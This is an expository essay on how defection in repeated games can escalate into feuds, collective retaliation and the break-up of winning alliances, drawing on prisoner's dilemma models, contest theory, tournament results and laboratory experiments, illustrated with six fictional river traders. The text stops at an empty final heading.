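# Defection, collective retaliation and the break-up of winning alliances in repeated multi-agent games

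## What is the sequence from defection to war to break-up, and what does it assume?

Game theory and the economics of conflict together suggest a sequence in which one player cheats, the victim hits back, allies join in, one coalition wins, and its members turn on each other. This sequence is a hypothesis, since threats of joint retaliation also prevent wars and some winning coalitions last. Both fields study players who have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Game theorists have mostly asked how such players keep cooperating when each could gain by cheating, while economists of conflict have asked how much the players spend on fighting, who wins, and what happens to the prize.

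Suppose that six traders, Ada, Ben, Cato, Dora, Emil and Fay, live along a river and exchange goods in pairs every week. One week Ada sends Ben a short load, and the next week he sends her nothing. Ada thinks his response was out of proportion, so she withholds her next payment to him, and he withholds another load. After a month of this, Ben burns one of Ada's boats. Emil, who depends on his trade with Ada, helps her burn two of Ben's. Cato and Dora join Ben, though Ada has never cheated them, and Fay stays neutral. Ben, Cato and Dora win and take Ada's and Emil's boats and landing places. Fay cannot resist the three of them, so she pays whatever toll they ask. The winners then have to divide the spoils, and Ben and Cato realize that they no longer need Dora's help.

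The withheld loads and payments are a *feud*, a series of alternating retaliations in which each side treats its own act as a response to the other's. *Collective retaliation* begins when Cato and Dora, whom nobody has harmed, attack Ada. The term also covers an attack on a player who did no harm but belongs to the offender's group. After the fight, Ben, Cato and Dora have *dominance*, which means their coalition is strong enough to impose its will on everyone outside it. *Break-up* happens if two of them drive out the third.

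### Why the pairs cooperate at first

The six traders are playing a *repeated game*, in which the same players meet round after round and can base their moves on what happened before. *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) studies self-interested individuals who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly in pairs, without a central authority. Six players form fifteen such pairs.

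In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. *Defection* means using an ordinary move of the game to gain at a partner's expense. The table gives Ada's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ada defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Taking turns at defecting is also worse than mutual cooperation, since each player would average only 2.5.

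Repetition changes the calculation if the players care enough about later rounds. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care. A payoff one round ahead counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. δ can also stand for the probability that the pair will meet again. The mathematics is nearly the same either way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025).

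A *trigger strategy* turns this concern for the future into a threat. The harshest version, called "grim", is to cooperate until the partner defects and then to defect for ever. The idea is almost as old as the game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the dilemma a hundred times in a row. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described the grim strategy and pointed out that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

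With the payoffs above, the condition takes three lines to work out. If Ada and Ben both play grim and neither defects, each receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If Ada defects now, she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good for her when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gives her 2 more in the current round and 2 less in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 the discounted losses add up to exactly 2. For other payoffs, the threshold is the temptation minus the reward, divided by the temptation minus the punishment. If the temptation rises from 5 to 9, the players need a discount factor of at least 3/4.

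The threat is credible because, once both players expect permanent defection, neither can do better than to defect. But the condition only makes cooperation possible, since permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a family of results, the folk theorem, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always. So when δ is above 1/2, Ada's honesty could be rational if she expects Ben to respond in the right way, but it is not guaranteed.

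The calculation makes two further assumptions. The first is that the players do not know when the game will end. If Ada and Ben knew that the river would dry up after week twenty, they would both cheat in week twenty, because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in week nineteen either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. (People do not in fact play this way, and Nash doubted that they could reason back through a hundred moves.) The second assumption is that the players see correctly what their partners did. Under the grim strategy, one misread delivery ends trade permanently. Even under tit for tat, the milder rule of copying the partner's last move, a single error can lead to a long series of retaliations.

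### Withholding trade and burning boats

So far, players have only chosen whether to send a load. However badly Ada and Ben treat each other one week, the same two players face the same moves and payoffs the next. *Open conflict* means spending resources to destroy, disable or dispossess another player, for example by burning a boat. Its effects last because the victim enters the next round weaker or does not play at all.

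Economists usually model such fighting as a *contest*, a game in which each side spends resources on arms to raise its chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, reviewed this literature. In the simplest version, the lottery form, a side's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by the total effort of all sides, much as if each had bought tickets in a draw:

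chance of winning for player i = Gᵢ / (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ),

where Gᵢ is what player i spends. Take two equal contenders for a prize worth 100. Each does best to spend 25, each wins half the time, and each can expect 50 − 25 = 25. An agreement to split the prize without arming would have given them 50 apiece. They cannot simply drift into that agreement, because if one side has no arms at all, the other can take everything with a trifling effort. With more contenders the waste grows. Six separate fighters would by the same formula spend about 83 of the 100 between them, and each could expect less than 3.

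The lottery form is used more for convenience than because evidence supports it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of how arms turn into victories. The usual forms also assume that the outcome between two parties depends only on their own arms, which leaves out a bystander such as Fay, whose strength might well restrain both sides. Extended versions give the defender an advantage or allow for a draw. The review *War and Conflict in Economics* reports that laboratory and field data in many cases confirm the basic implications of the wider theory but also challenge the way economists usually model conflict.

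In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, two equal parties dispute a resource in each of two periods. They arm, then either divide the resource or fight over it. War destroys part of the resource in both periods, so in any single period both would rather settle. But whoever loses a war in the first period is out of the game in the second, which leaves the winner with the whole remaining resource and nobody to arm against.

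Suppose the resource is worth 100 in each of two periods, the parties value both periods equally, and war destroys a tenth of the resource. Fighting gives each side an even chance of winning 90 in both periods, which is worth 90 on average. Settling gives each side 50 in both periods, minus 22.5 spent on arms in the second, for a total of 77.5. First-period arms cost the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison. Both sides therefore do better on average by fighting, even though each knows it may be destroyed in the war. The two options break even when war destroys a fifth of the resource.

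For other discount factors, and with the lottery form, both sides prefer war when the share of the resource that survives the fighting is greater than (1 + δ)/(1 + 1.5δ). At δ = 0.1 they will fight only if war destroys less than about 4 per cent of the resource; at δ = 0.5 the limit is about 14 per cent, and at δ = 1 it is 20 per cent. Patience therefore makes war more attractive here, because players who value the future gain more from eliminating a rival, whereas under the trigger strategy it supports cooperation, because they lose more when the partnership ends. Even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or acts in anger, they can both prefer war because they cannot commit to future limits on arms and because victory changes their relative positions.

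I would not set this result against the condition δ ≥ 1/2 as though one of them had to be wrong.

The model has only two periods, so it cannot include the long run of later punishments on which the trigger strategy depends. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that in models of indefinitely repeated play, greater concern for the future widens the set of peaceful arrangements that the parties can sustain, while in some other models it increases the incentive to arm. The results differ because patience favours restraint when a hostile act only spoils the next exchange, but may favour striking first when the act can remove the opponent.

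This is a serious difficulty for a theory with a fixed set of players, because a threat works only if somebody will be there to carry it out. Ben's threat to punish Ada for ever cannot deter her if she can put him out of business. The threat also weakens if outside events might end their trade. Suppose that Ada and Ben have a discount factor of 0.6, which is above the threshold for cooperation, and that a war among their neighbours then leaves only an 80 per cent chance each week that both will still be trading the week after. Their effective discount factor falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the grim strategy can no longer sustain their cooperation even though neither has wronged the other.

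### Coalitions and alliances

A *coalition* is a set of players who act together in a given fight or vote. An *alliance* is a coalition that its members maintain over time through promises or expectations that no outside authority enforces. If Cato joins Ben for one raid because he wants Ada's landing place, the two form a coalition, but if they have long expected each other's help and planned around it, they have an alliance.

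The lottery form extends to coalitions whose members pool their efforts. If each trader on the river puts in 10 units, Ben, Cato and Dora have 30 against Ada and Emil's 20, and win with a probability of 30/50, or 60 per cent. If Ben and Cato later turn on Dora, they have 20 against 10 and win two times in three. These figures assume fixed efforts, but real allies choose how much to contribute, and each has a reason to let the others do the fighting.

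Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, surveyed the formal models of such groupings and described two risks that every ally faces. The first is abandonment, where the partner fails to help. The second is entrapment, where the partner, emboldened by the alliance, starts fights or takes risks that harm its allies. Through entrapment, Cato may find himself at war over a short load of goods meant for someone else.

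### How the pieces fit together

No single theorem covers the whole sequence from Ada's short load to Dora's expulsion. The theory of repeated games explains how a pair can sustain cooperation and what happens when a threat goes wrong, but in its standard form no player ever leaves the game. Contest models let players lose everything, but they usually begin with a disputed prize and don't need a first offence. Work on alliances is divided between political science and economics, which Bloch presents separately because they address different questions and use different basic models. He also notes that economists had studied contests whose winners then fight one another, but only in very restrictive settings.

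Garfinkel (2002), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, covers the longest stretch of the sequence in one model. Alliances compete in a winner-take-all contest for a resource, the winning alliance uses it in joint production, and its members then come into conflict over the product. The model therefore connects dominance to the quarrel among the winners, but it doesn't include the feud that was supposed to start the war.

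So the sequence can stop at any of its four steps. Even if each step followed from the one before it seven times in ten, the whole sequence would occur only about once in four. The feud may never start, because Ada foresees the punishment or because Ben lets one short load pass. Allies may stay away. Bloch cites a 1980 study of interstate alliances that found that only 27 per cent of allies fulfilled their commitments. Later work that considered the exact terms of the treaties, many of which require help only in specified circumstances, put the figure closer to 75 per cent. The higher figure seems the better measure of whether allies keep their promises, but it also means that many treaties never obliged the ally to fight.

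There may be no dominant side, either because the fighting ends in a draw or a settlement or because all the players reach an agreement before it begins. In some of the models in Bloch's survey, all the players often form a single coalition, since this lets them share the prize peacefully and waste nothing on arms. The puzzle in those models is why universal peace does not always prevail.

A coalition can survive a quarrel over the spoils. In Garfinkel's model, members form alliances knowing that they will later fight each other over what they win. These alliances are still stable under conditions she considers reasonable, because joining forces reduces the resources used up in the first contest. Whether Ben and Cato would go on to expel Dora depends on what the two can do without her, and on what each expects the other to do once she is gone.

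## How does one defection become a lasting feud?

A feud can start even if neither side means to cheat. Suppose Ada and Ben both play tit for tat, copying each other's last move, and both begin by sending a full load. They each earn 3 a week as long as every delivery arrives. Then one week Ada's boatman forgets to sail, and Ben gets nothing. The next week Ben withholds his load in response, while Ada sends hers because Ben cooperated the week before. In the third week Ada copies Ben's defection and withholds, while Ben copies her cooperation and sends. They continue to alternate, with one withholding each week while the other sends a full load.

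Each of them now collects 5 one week and 0 the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. A second error ends this alternation in one of two equally likely ways. If the player due to retaliate sends a load by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate fails to deliver, both have defected, so each copies the other's defection and earns 1 a week until one of them delivers by mistake.

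To see where repeated errors lead, follow a single move as the players copy it back and forth. Ada's move in week one becomes Ben's in week two, Ada's again in week three, and so on. Ben's move in week one travels the other way. The whole game consists of these two chains of copies, which never touch. An error switches one chain from cooperation to defection or back, and the chain stays switched until another error hits it. Since errors work in both directions at the same rate, each chain spends half of a long game on cooperation and half on defection. The chains are independent, so mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the two one-sided outcomes each take up a quarter of the weeks, and the average payoff is

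(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The players eventually do only as well as two players tossing coins, and rarer errors just delay this result. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that a given chain is on cooperation in week t is (1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2. With one error in a hundred moves, the expected payoff falls to about 2.58 by week 50 and 2.27 by week 200.

### Three ways to end the exchange

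A better rule has to let an accident pass without inviting deliberate cheating. *Generous tit for tat* does this by chance: it always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also forgives a defection with some probability g. The most generous safe value depends on the temptation T, the reward R, the punishment P and the sucker's payoff S:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term prevents one way of exploiting the rule. A partner who cheats once and then cooperates gains T − R = 2 immediately, but with probability 1 − g Ada retaliates the next week and he loses R − S = 3. He has no net gain on average if 2 ≤ 3(1 − g), so g can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 when Ada forgives him and 1 when she doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no more than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation as long as g is at most 1/2. Both limits must hold, so Ada can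 forgive at most one defection in three.

That figure is for players who care about next week as much as this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who cheats once gives less weight to the later punishment, so the limit drops to about one in four.

Players using *contrite tit for tat* keep track of who was in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation loses her good standing, accepts one retaliation without answering it, and recovers her standing by cooperating. After the forgotten delivery, Ben withholds one load while Ada sends hers, and then both resume deliveries.

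A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats her last move if it earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0, regardless of who was to blame. After the accident, Ada defects again because she earned 5, and Ben switches to defection because he earned 0. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation in the third week.

The table compares pairs of players who use the same rule and whose moves misfire one time in a hundred. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and Ada's move is listed first.

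| Rule | Moves after Ada's accidental defection | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, until another error | 2.25 |
| Generous tit for tat | The same alternation, with a one-in-three chance of ending at each reply | 2.97 |
| Contrite tit for tat | DC, CD, CC | 2.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC | 2.95 |

The small differences among the last three rules matter less than their weaknesses. Contrition works when the culprit knows she slipped. But if Ada did send her load and Ben miscounted it, he thinks his retaliation is justified and she thinks it is unprovoked. Neither sees anything to be contrite about, so they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from either kind of error, but it defends poorly against a permanent defector because it cooperates every other week. The defector would alternately earn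 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is as much as he would earn from honest trade. Generous tit for tat avoids both problems, but its quarrels usually last a little longer.

### Tit for tat's record in tournaments

Tit for tat's reputation comes largely from two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Each submitted program played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against all the others. Tit for tat had the highest average score both times, under rules that did not include accidental moves.

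Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of all 63 entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won another 31 per cent, so it might well have won the original with different random draws. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit for tat but has extra routines for escaping from mutual defection and from alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems to be playing at random or mostly defecting, and if so it starts defecting.

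Those routines were rarely needed in 1980. Programs cooperated on about 75 per cent of their moves, partly because many contestants already knew that tit for tat had won the first round. When Knight and colleagues let 1 per cent of moves misfire, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and Borufsen's entry came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. They concede that this test is a little unfair, since contestants who expected errors would have written different programs.

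The choice of opponents matters too. With 209 newer strategies added to the original field, and no errors, Borufsen's program came sixteenth out of 272, the highest of the 1980 entries. In a smaller mixed field, generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate of one in three came third and plain tit for tat fourth, less than a hundredth of a point apart. But when the researchers added one to four newcomers to the original 63, in every possible combination, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time. *A new preprint*, a blog post by one of the researchers, treats this as evidence of how well Axelrod's field suited tit for tat, and calls generalizing from that tournament a mistake.

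Cleverer strategies limit the damage from accidents, but they do not remove it when they face a mix of opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit for tat never won. When 5 per cent of moves were changed by error, the winner was a program that analyses its opponent's behaviour and was designed to cope with errors. It averaged 2.57 points a turn, against 2.96 for the best program in the tournament without errors.

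### When each side takes the other for an enemy

The rules so far respond only to moves, but people also draw conclusions about character. One bad week may convince Ben that Ada has always been an enemy. In the *spiral model* of conflict, which political scientists associate mainly with Robert Jervis's work in the 1970s, a group that sees an apparently aggressive act infers that the other group is aggressive and responds aggressively. The other group does not realize that this is a response to its own behaviour and takes it as proof of hostility. In 1997, Andrew Kydd restated the argument as a formal game between states that are unsure of each other's motives and revise their beliefs rationally.

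Bayes' rule shows what the inference depends on. Let h be the probability that Ben gives to Ada's being hostile before the missing load, and let f be the probability that a peaceful Ada would have appeared to do the same thing. Afterwards he should believe that she is hostile with probability

h/(h + (1 − h)f).

If h is 10 per cent, Ben's suspicion rises to 69 per cent when f is 5 per cent, but only to 18 per cent when f is 50 per cent. So the spiral depends on how readily Ben can imagine an innocent explanation. He will set f too low if he means no harm and assumes that Ada knows it, because he then sees no reason for her to act out of fear.

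This explains how a conflict starts but not why it would ever stop. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) offer an answer in which f grows over time. In their model, two groups take turns acting, and a new member acts in each period. She sees only a noisy signal of how the last member of the other group treated her side. A peaceful act looks aggressive with probability π, but an aggressive act never looks peaceful. There is a small probability μ₀ that the other group's members always attack. Everyone else wants to answer peace with peace and aggression with aggression, and both sides prefer peace.

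The first person to see a hostile signal has two explanations to choose from, a truly hostile group or a single misreading, and the misreading is unlikely. She therefore attacks, and her successors on both sides reply in kind. Someone who sees a hostile signal in period t, however, knows that a misreading in any of the t periods so far could have set off the fighting. The probability that at least one occurred is 1 − (1 − π)ᵗ, which takes the place of f:

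μₜ = μ₀/(μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

As t grows, an accident becomes almost certain, so hostile acts no longer carry information about the other side's nature, and μₜ, the belief that it is truly hostile, falls back towards μ₀. Once μₜ drops below a threshold set by the payoffs, one side finds it worthwhile to try a peaceful act. If the other side is not truly hostile, peace returns and lasts until the next misreading.

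For example, suppose mutual peace is worth 3, mutual aggression 1, and peace in the face of aggression 0. The prior probability that a group is hostile is 10 per cent, and the chance of misreading is 1 per cent. A player will then act peacefully only if she believes the probability that the other group is hostile is below about 66.3 per cent. A hostile signal in the first period raises her estimate from 10 to 92 per cent. The same signal would leave it at 69 per cent in the fifth period and 65.5 per cent in the sixth, so the fighting stops in the sixth period, when her estimate is first below the threshold.

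In the example, two peaceful groups still spend about 3 per cent of their time in conflict if misreadings become ten times rarer. Spirals start less often, but a hostile signal is more convincing when it comes, and the groups wait until period 58 before they try to cooperate again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that the losses from conflict do not vanish as the error rate approaches zero unless the prior suspicion of the other group shrinks as well.

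The model depends heavily on forgetting. If a group could find out that its own misread act had begun the fighting, it would know that the other side's attacks were no evidence of that side's nature, and it would make peace at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that some restarts still occur when players remember any fixed number of past signals, or when they don't know how long the two groups have been interacting. But they note that a rival model, in which information builds up over time, leads to permanent war or permanent peace instead of cycles.

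Their result also holds only if a peaceful player wants to keep the peace when the other side does. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs in each encounter, their short-lived players would always defect. Their historical example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from the 1850s and fought again after a Liberal leader was murdered in 1948. The two sides made a lasting peace in 1957 under a power-sharing agreement that some of the most hard-line leaders helped to bring about. This pattern fits the model, but exhaustion on both sides could also produce it.

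### Feuds in the laboratory

A tit-for-tat player can only cooperate or defect, so her retaliation is never larger than the offence, but real retaliation can be. In 2003 Shergill, Bays and colleagues, in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a force sensor. A motor started the exchange with a gentle push of 0.25 newtons. The researchers told each volunteer to match the force he or she had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. Force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent at each turn, and after eight turns it had grown by 3.2 newtons.

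The cause seems to be that people feel the forces they produce themselves as weaker than forces from outside. The researchers asked twelve more volunteers to reproduce a push on their own left finger. They pressed too hard when they used the other hand directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. So both people in a shoving match may honestly say that the other hit harder. The study was small and tested only fingertips, so it doesn't show whether people also underrate the harm they do by withholding goods or burning boats. University of Chicago research, reported in Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate*, provides some evidence of a related bias. People punished stinginess more than they rewarded generosity, even when the slight was imaginary.

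*Vendettas* (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2014) reports an experiment in which two players compete for a single money prize, each starting with some probability of winning it. On each turn, a player may either leave the probabilities alone or take a block of the other's. Part of each block taken is lost, so a long exchange may leave neither player with much chance of winning. The game ends when both stop taking or when there is nothing left to take. In two-thirds of cases, the players ended up with the worst possible outcome. Large losses occurred even when an attack brought no immediate gain.

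Sugden and Wang (2020) adapted the game in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*. They point out that a desire to retaliate cannot easily explain the first attack, because nobody has been hurt yet. The taking also doesn't look like a beginner's mistake, since it fell only a little when players repeated the game. Vendettas were common even between players who started equal, though they were more frequent when one began ahead. Players who reported more anger during the game took more.

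Retaliation can quickly destroy most of the prize. According to Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, the winner of a card game started with nine lottery tickets and the loser with three. The two could then take tickets from each other, with the loser moving first. Each seizure took three tickets but destroyed two of them, so the taker gained only one. If both players take three tickets whenever they can, five seizures leave the winner with two of the original twelve tickets and the loser with none.

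In that experiment, 32.5 per cent of the losers chose not to start a vendetta, even though they had fewer tickets and the first move. Chlaß, who argues that the design has serious flaws, thinks some of them may have held back to compensate their opponents for having fewer options in the taking game. That is possible, but prudence would explain the same choice.

Fear of retaliation can hold people back. In *Pointless vendettas* (2009), two groups of four met for ten rounds, and each player could pay to reduce the earnings of the other group's members without gaining anything. Destruction stayed at 13 per cent, which the study attributes to fear of revenge. This result differs greatly from that of the two-player game, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to group size alone.

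Fear of a feud can also protect cheats. In a public good game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits them all, and a free rider profits by paying nothing. Contributions rise when members can pay to punish free riders who cannot retaliate. Sugden and Wang cite a 2008 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis in which free riders could punish their punishers. Cooperators became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. The mere prospect of a feud is enough to make people put up with the original offence. Ben avoids a feud by letting Ada's short load pass, but if she sent it deliberately, she learns that she can do it again.

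Delaying retaliation is a less demanding remedy, since no one has to give up the right to retaliate. Bolle and colleagues found that cooling-off periods reduced aggression in their game, which fits the link between anger and taking.

Most laboratory games fix how much harm a player can do, whereas the weaker party in a real argument can leave and come back with a weapon. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* suggests that fixing the harm may help explain why studies disagree about whether aggression discourages or provokes retaliation.

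## Why do allies retaliate for an attack on one member?

Ada has never cheated Cato. When he burns one of her boats on Ben's behalf, he risks his own boat to make her more honest, which benefits everyone who trades with her. Suppose Cato loses 4 in the raid, and Ada's five partners, including Cato, each save 2 as a result. Together they save 10, more than the 4 Cato loses, so the raid is worthwhile for the group, but Cato himself ends up 2 worse off. He would rather leave it to Dora, who would rather leave it to him. To explain why allies retaliate anyway, we need either a punishment that involves little loss for the bystander or some private benefit from helping.

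### How punishment spreads among strangers

Refusing to trade with someone can punish them at little loss to the punisher. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) studied communities whose members change partners over time and showed that cheating one person can bring sanctions from others, even when everyone is self-interested and knows only their own experience.

Suppose the six traders wear masks and meet a random partner each week. Nobody knows who their partner is or what happened at the other meetings. They all follow a *contagion strategy*, cooperating until they meet a defection and then defecting against everyone. If Ada starts defecting, her first partner starts defecting the next week, and then everyone those two meet starts defecting too. On average, all six are defecting after three and a half weeks. If Ada is patient enough, she cooperates to avoid this collapse.

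Suppose Ben was Ada's first victim. He now cheats people who have done him no harm, because defecting gives him a higher payoff in any single meeting. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains that his only reason to hold back is that every new defector brings the general collapse closer. With these payoffs, Ben does better by defecting however patient he is. But if the payoff for cheating a cooperator were only 3.5 instead of 5, a very patient Ben would do better by holding off, and the threat that was supposed to restrain Ada would not be credible.

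The table gives the lowest discount factor at which honesty pays for Ada, with random weekly pairing and the usual payoffs.

| What the traders know | Who punishes Ada | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they are meeting, but nothing about other meetings | Only the trader she cheated | 0.83 |
| Only what happened to them, with all partners masked | Everyone, once defection has spread | 0.74 |
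| Who cheated whom, as soon as it happens | Everyone, and they punish only Ada | 0.50 |

A private grudge is the weakest threat because Ada loses just one of her five partners. Contagion eventually leaves her with none, but it also ruins trade for five people who did nothing wrong.

An accidental defection would cause the same collapse. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, dealt with this by adding an amnesty. Each week the traders all see a random public event, such as the weather on market day, and after certain outcomes they all go back to cooperating. The amnesty limits the damage from a mistake. It also makes the threat more credible, because Ben gains less from slowing a collapse that will soon end anyway. If the six traders have a discount factor of 0.9, they can set the probability of an amnesty at up to about 18 per cent a week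 and still deter cheating. At that probability, a collapse lasts about six weeks on average.

Ellison's remedy works for rare and unconnected mistakes, but it fails if a few people cheat all the time. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya. If each member of a community has a small, fixed chance of being a constant defector, partners are anonymous and the community is large enough, nearly everyone ends up defecting, however patient they are. For example, if each of a thousand traders has a 1 per cent chance of always cheating, there will usually be between about 7 and 13 cheats. Nobody can tell if an ordinary trader cheats as well, so ordinary traders have no reason to be honest.

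Removing the masks doesn't solve the problem if two particular traders rarely meet. Each week, a trader learns only what that week's partner did. Checking on all 999 others in person would take at least 999 weeks, and a punishment that far away deters nobody. News spreads much faster if partners tell each other what they know about everyone else. The number of people who have heard about an offence can then double every week, so the news could reach a thousand people in as little as ten weeks. Wolitzky and Sugaya show that such talk can restore cooperation under fairly mild conditions.

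People also need a reason to gossip honestly. In several of the models that Wolitzky surveys, permanent punishment discourages reporting, whereas temporary punishment can make honest reports worthwhile. Fear of reprisal also discourages honest reports. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers tended to rate buyers just after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings, probably to stop this.

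The evidence that strangers punish by contagion is weak. In laboratory games, a cooperative norm emerged when the same people stayed paired but not when they were randomly rematched. The theory also explains a boycott better than a raid. Contagion works in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is profitable in itself. But a buyer who has seen one seller supply bad goods gains nothing by refusing to buy from the next seller unless she thinks he will cheat her too. Wolitzky describes a solution by Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz, in which offences go unpunished during a long opening phase. By the time a buyer has to start punishing, she can believe that many others are about to do the same.

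Burning a boat is harder to explain than refusing to buy, since Cato loses something by it whatever the others do. He might still join a raid if he expects enough others to come, because a larger party runs less risk and can take more.

### Groups that answer for their members

A victim of cheating can often tell which group the offender came from but not which member it was. James Fearon and David Laitin analysed this case in 1996 in a model of relations between ethnic groups. As Wolitzky notes, they started from the fragility of contagion and asked when a dispute between two people spreads and when the offender's own group contains it.

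Suppose two villages on the river, Upstream and Downstream, have ten traders each. Traders meet at random, and on average half of the ten weekly meetings are between villages. Traders know their neighbours and remember what each has done. They can tell which village a stranger comes from, but not who the stranger is. Now an Upstream trader cheats someone from Downstream.

In the *spiral equilibrium*, the two villages stop cooperating with each other:

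1. The victim tells her neighbours that someone from Upstream cheated her.
2. For an agreed number of weeks, every Downstream trader defects against every Upstream trader, and every Upstream trader does the same in return. Trade within each village continues as usual.
3. When the time is up, the villages resume cooperation.

A Downstream trader whom nobody has cheated joins the retaliation because she expects the Upstream trader she faces to defect, and cooperating would then get her 0 instead of 1. Fear of this breakdown keeps traders cooperating, so if nobody makes a mistake, the threat is never carried out.

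*In-group policing* works differently:

1. Downstream traders ignore the offence and go on cooperating with Upstream.
2. Upstream traders, who know or can find out which of them did it, punish her themselves. For a set number of weeks she has to send a full load to any neighbour she meets, and the neighbour sends nothing.
3. If she submits, she regains her standing. If she refuses, the punishment starts again.

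Each neighbour gains by punishing the offender, collecting 5 instead of 3. Downstream traders have no reason to take revenge, because their own village would punish an attack on an innocent Upstream trader as a new offence. The offender is like a contrite tit-for-tat player, except that her neighbours make sure she accepts the punishment.

How well each threat deters depends on how often the villages deal with each other. Let p be the share of a trader's meetings that are with the other village, and T the length of the punishment in weeks. Cheating brings a gain of 2. If the traders give next month nearly the same weight as this week, a spiral costs the offender 2 in each meeting with the other village, so it deters her when

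2pT ≥ 2.

Policing costs her 3 in each meeting with a neighbour, so it deters her when

3(1 − p)T ≥ 2.

When half of all meetings are between villages (p = 1/2), two weeks are enough under either system. When only one meeting in ten is between villages, a spiral has to last ten weeks, while one week of policing is enough. The threat of a spiral is therefore weakest between groups that rarely meet.

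The two systems differ far more in how much the villages lose after a mistake. Suppose an Upstream trader's boat sinks and Downstream takes the missing load for cheating. In a two-week spiral, the villages meet five times a week and each side earns 1 point per meeting instead of 3, so they lose 40 points between them. With two weeks of policing, the unlucky trader can expect to meet one neighbour in that time. She loses 3 points and the neighbour gains 2, for a net loss of 1.

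Mistakes also become more frequent as groups grow. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the chance each week of an accident that could start a spiral of retaliation is about 10 per cent for villages of ten and 63 per cent for villages of a hundred, which would hardly ever be at peace.

Policing looks better than a spiral in every respect except the information it needs. A spiral requires only that people can tell the villages apart, while policing requires Upstream to be able to identify the offender and be willing to punish her for harming an outsider, and Downstream to trust it to do so. If Upstream shelters her, Downstream may have only the threat of collective retaliation left. That threat can give Upstream a reason to start policing, which is probably the best argument for holding a whole group liable. Where there is no state to punish individuals, the offender's relatives may be the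 only people able to control her, and threatening them gives them a reason to try.

Field evidence supports the assumption that people can sanction members of their own group more easily than outsiders. Wolitzky cites a study in rural western Kenya for which Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty read the minutes of school committee meetings. In ethnically mixed areas, schools had less money and committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees. In experiments in Kampala, people were more generous to their own ethnic group than to others only when the recipient could see who was giving, which suggests that they feared punishment from that group. Neither study looked at how groups treat members who harm outsiders, so they show that groups can police their own members but not that they do so to keep the peace.

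### What allies owe each other

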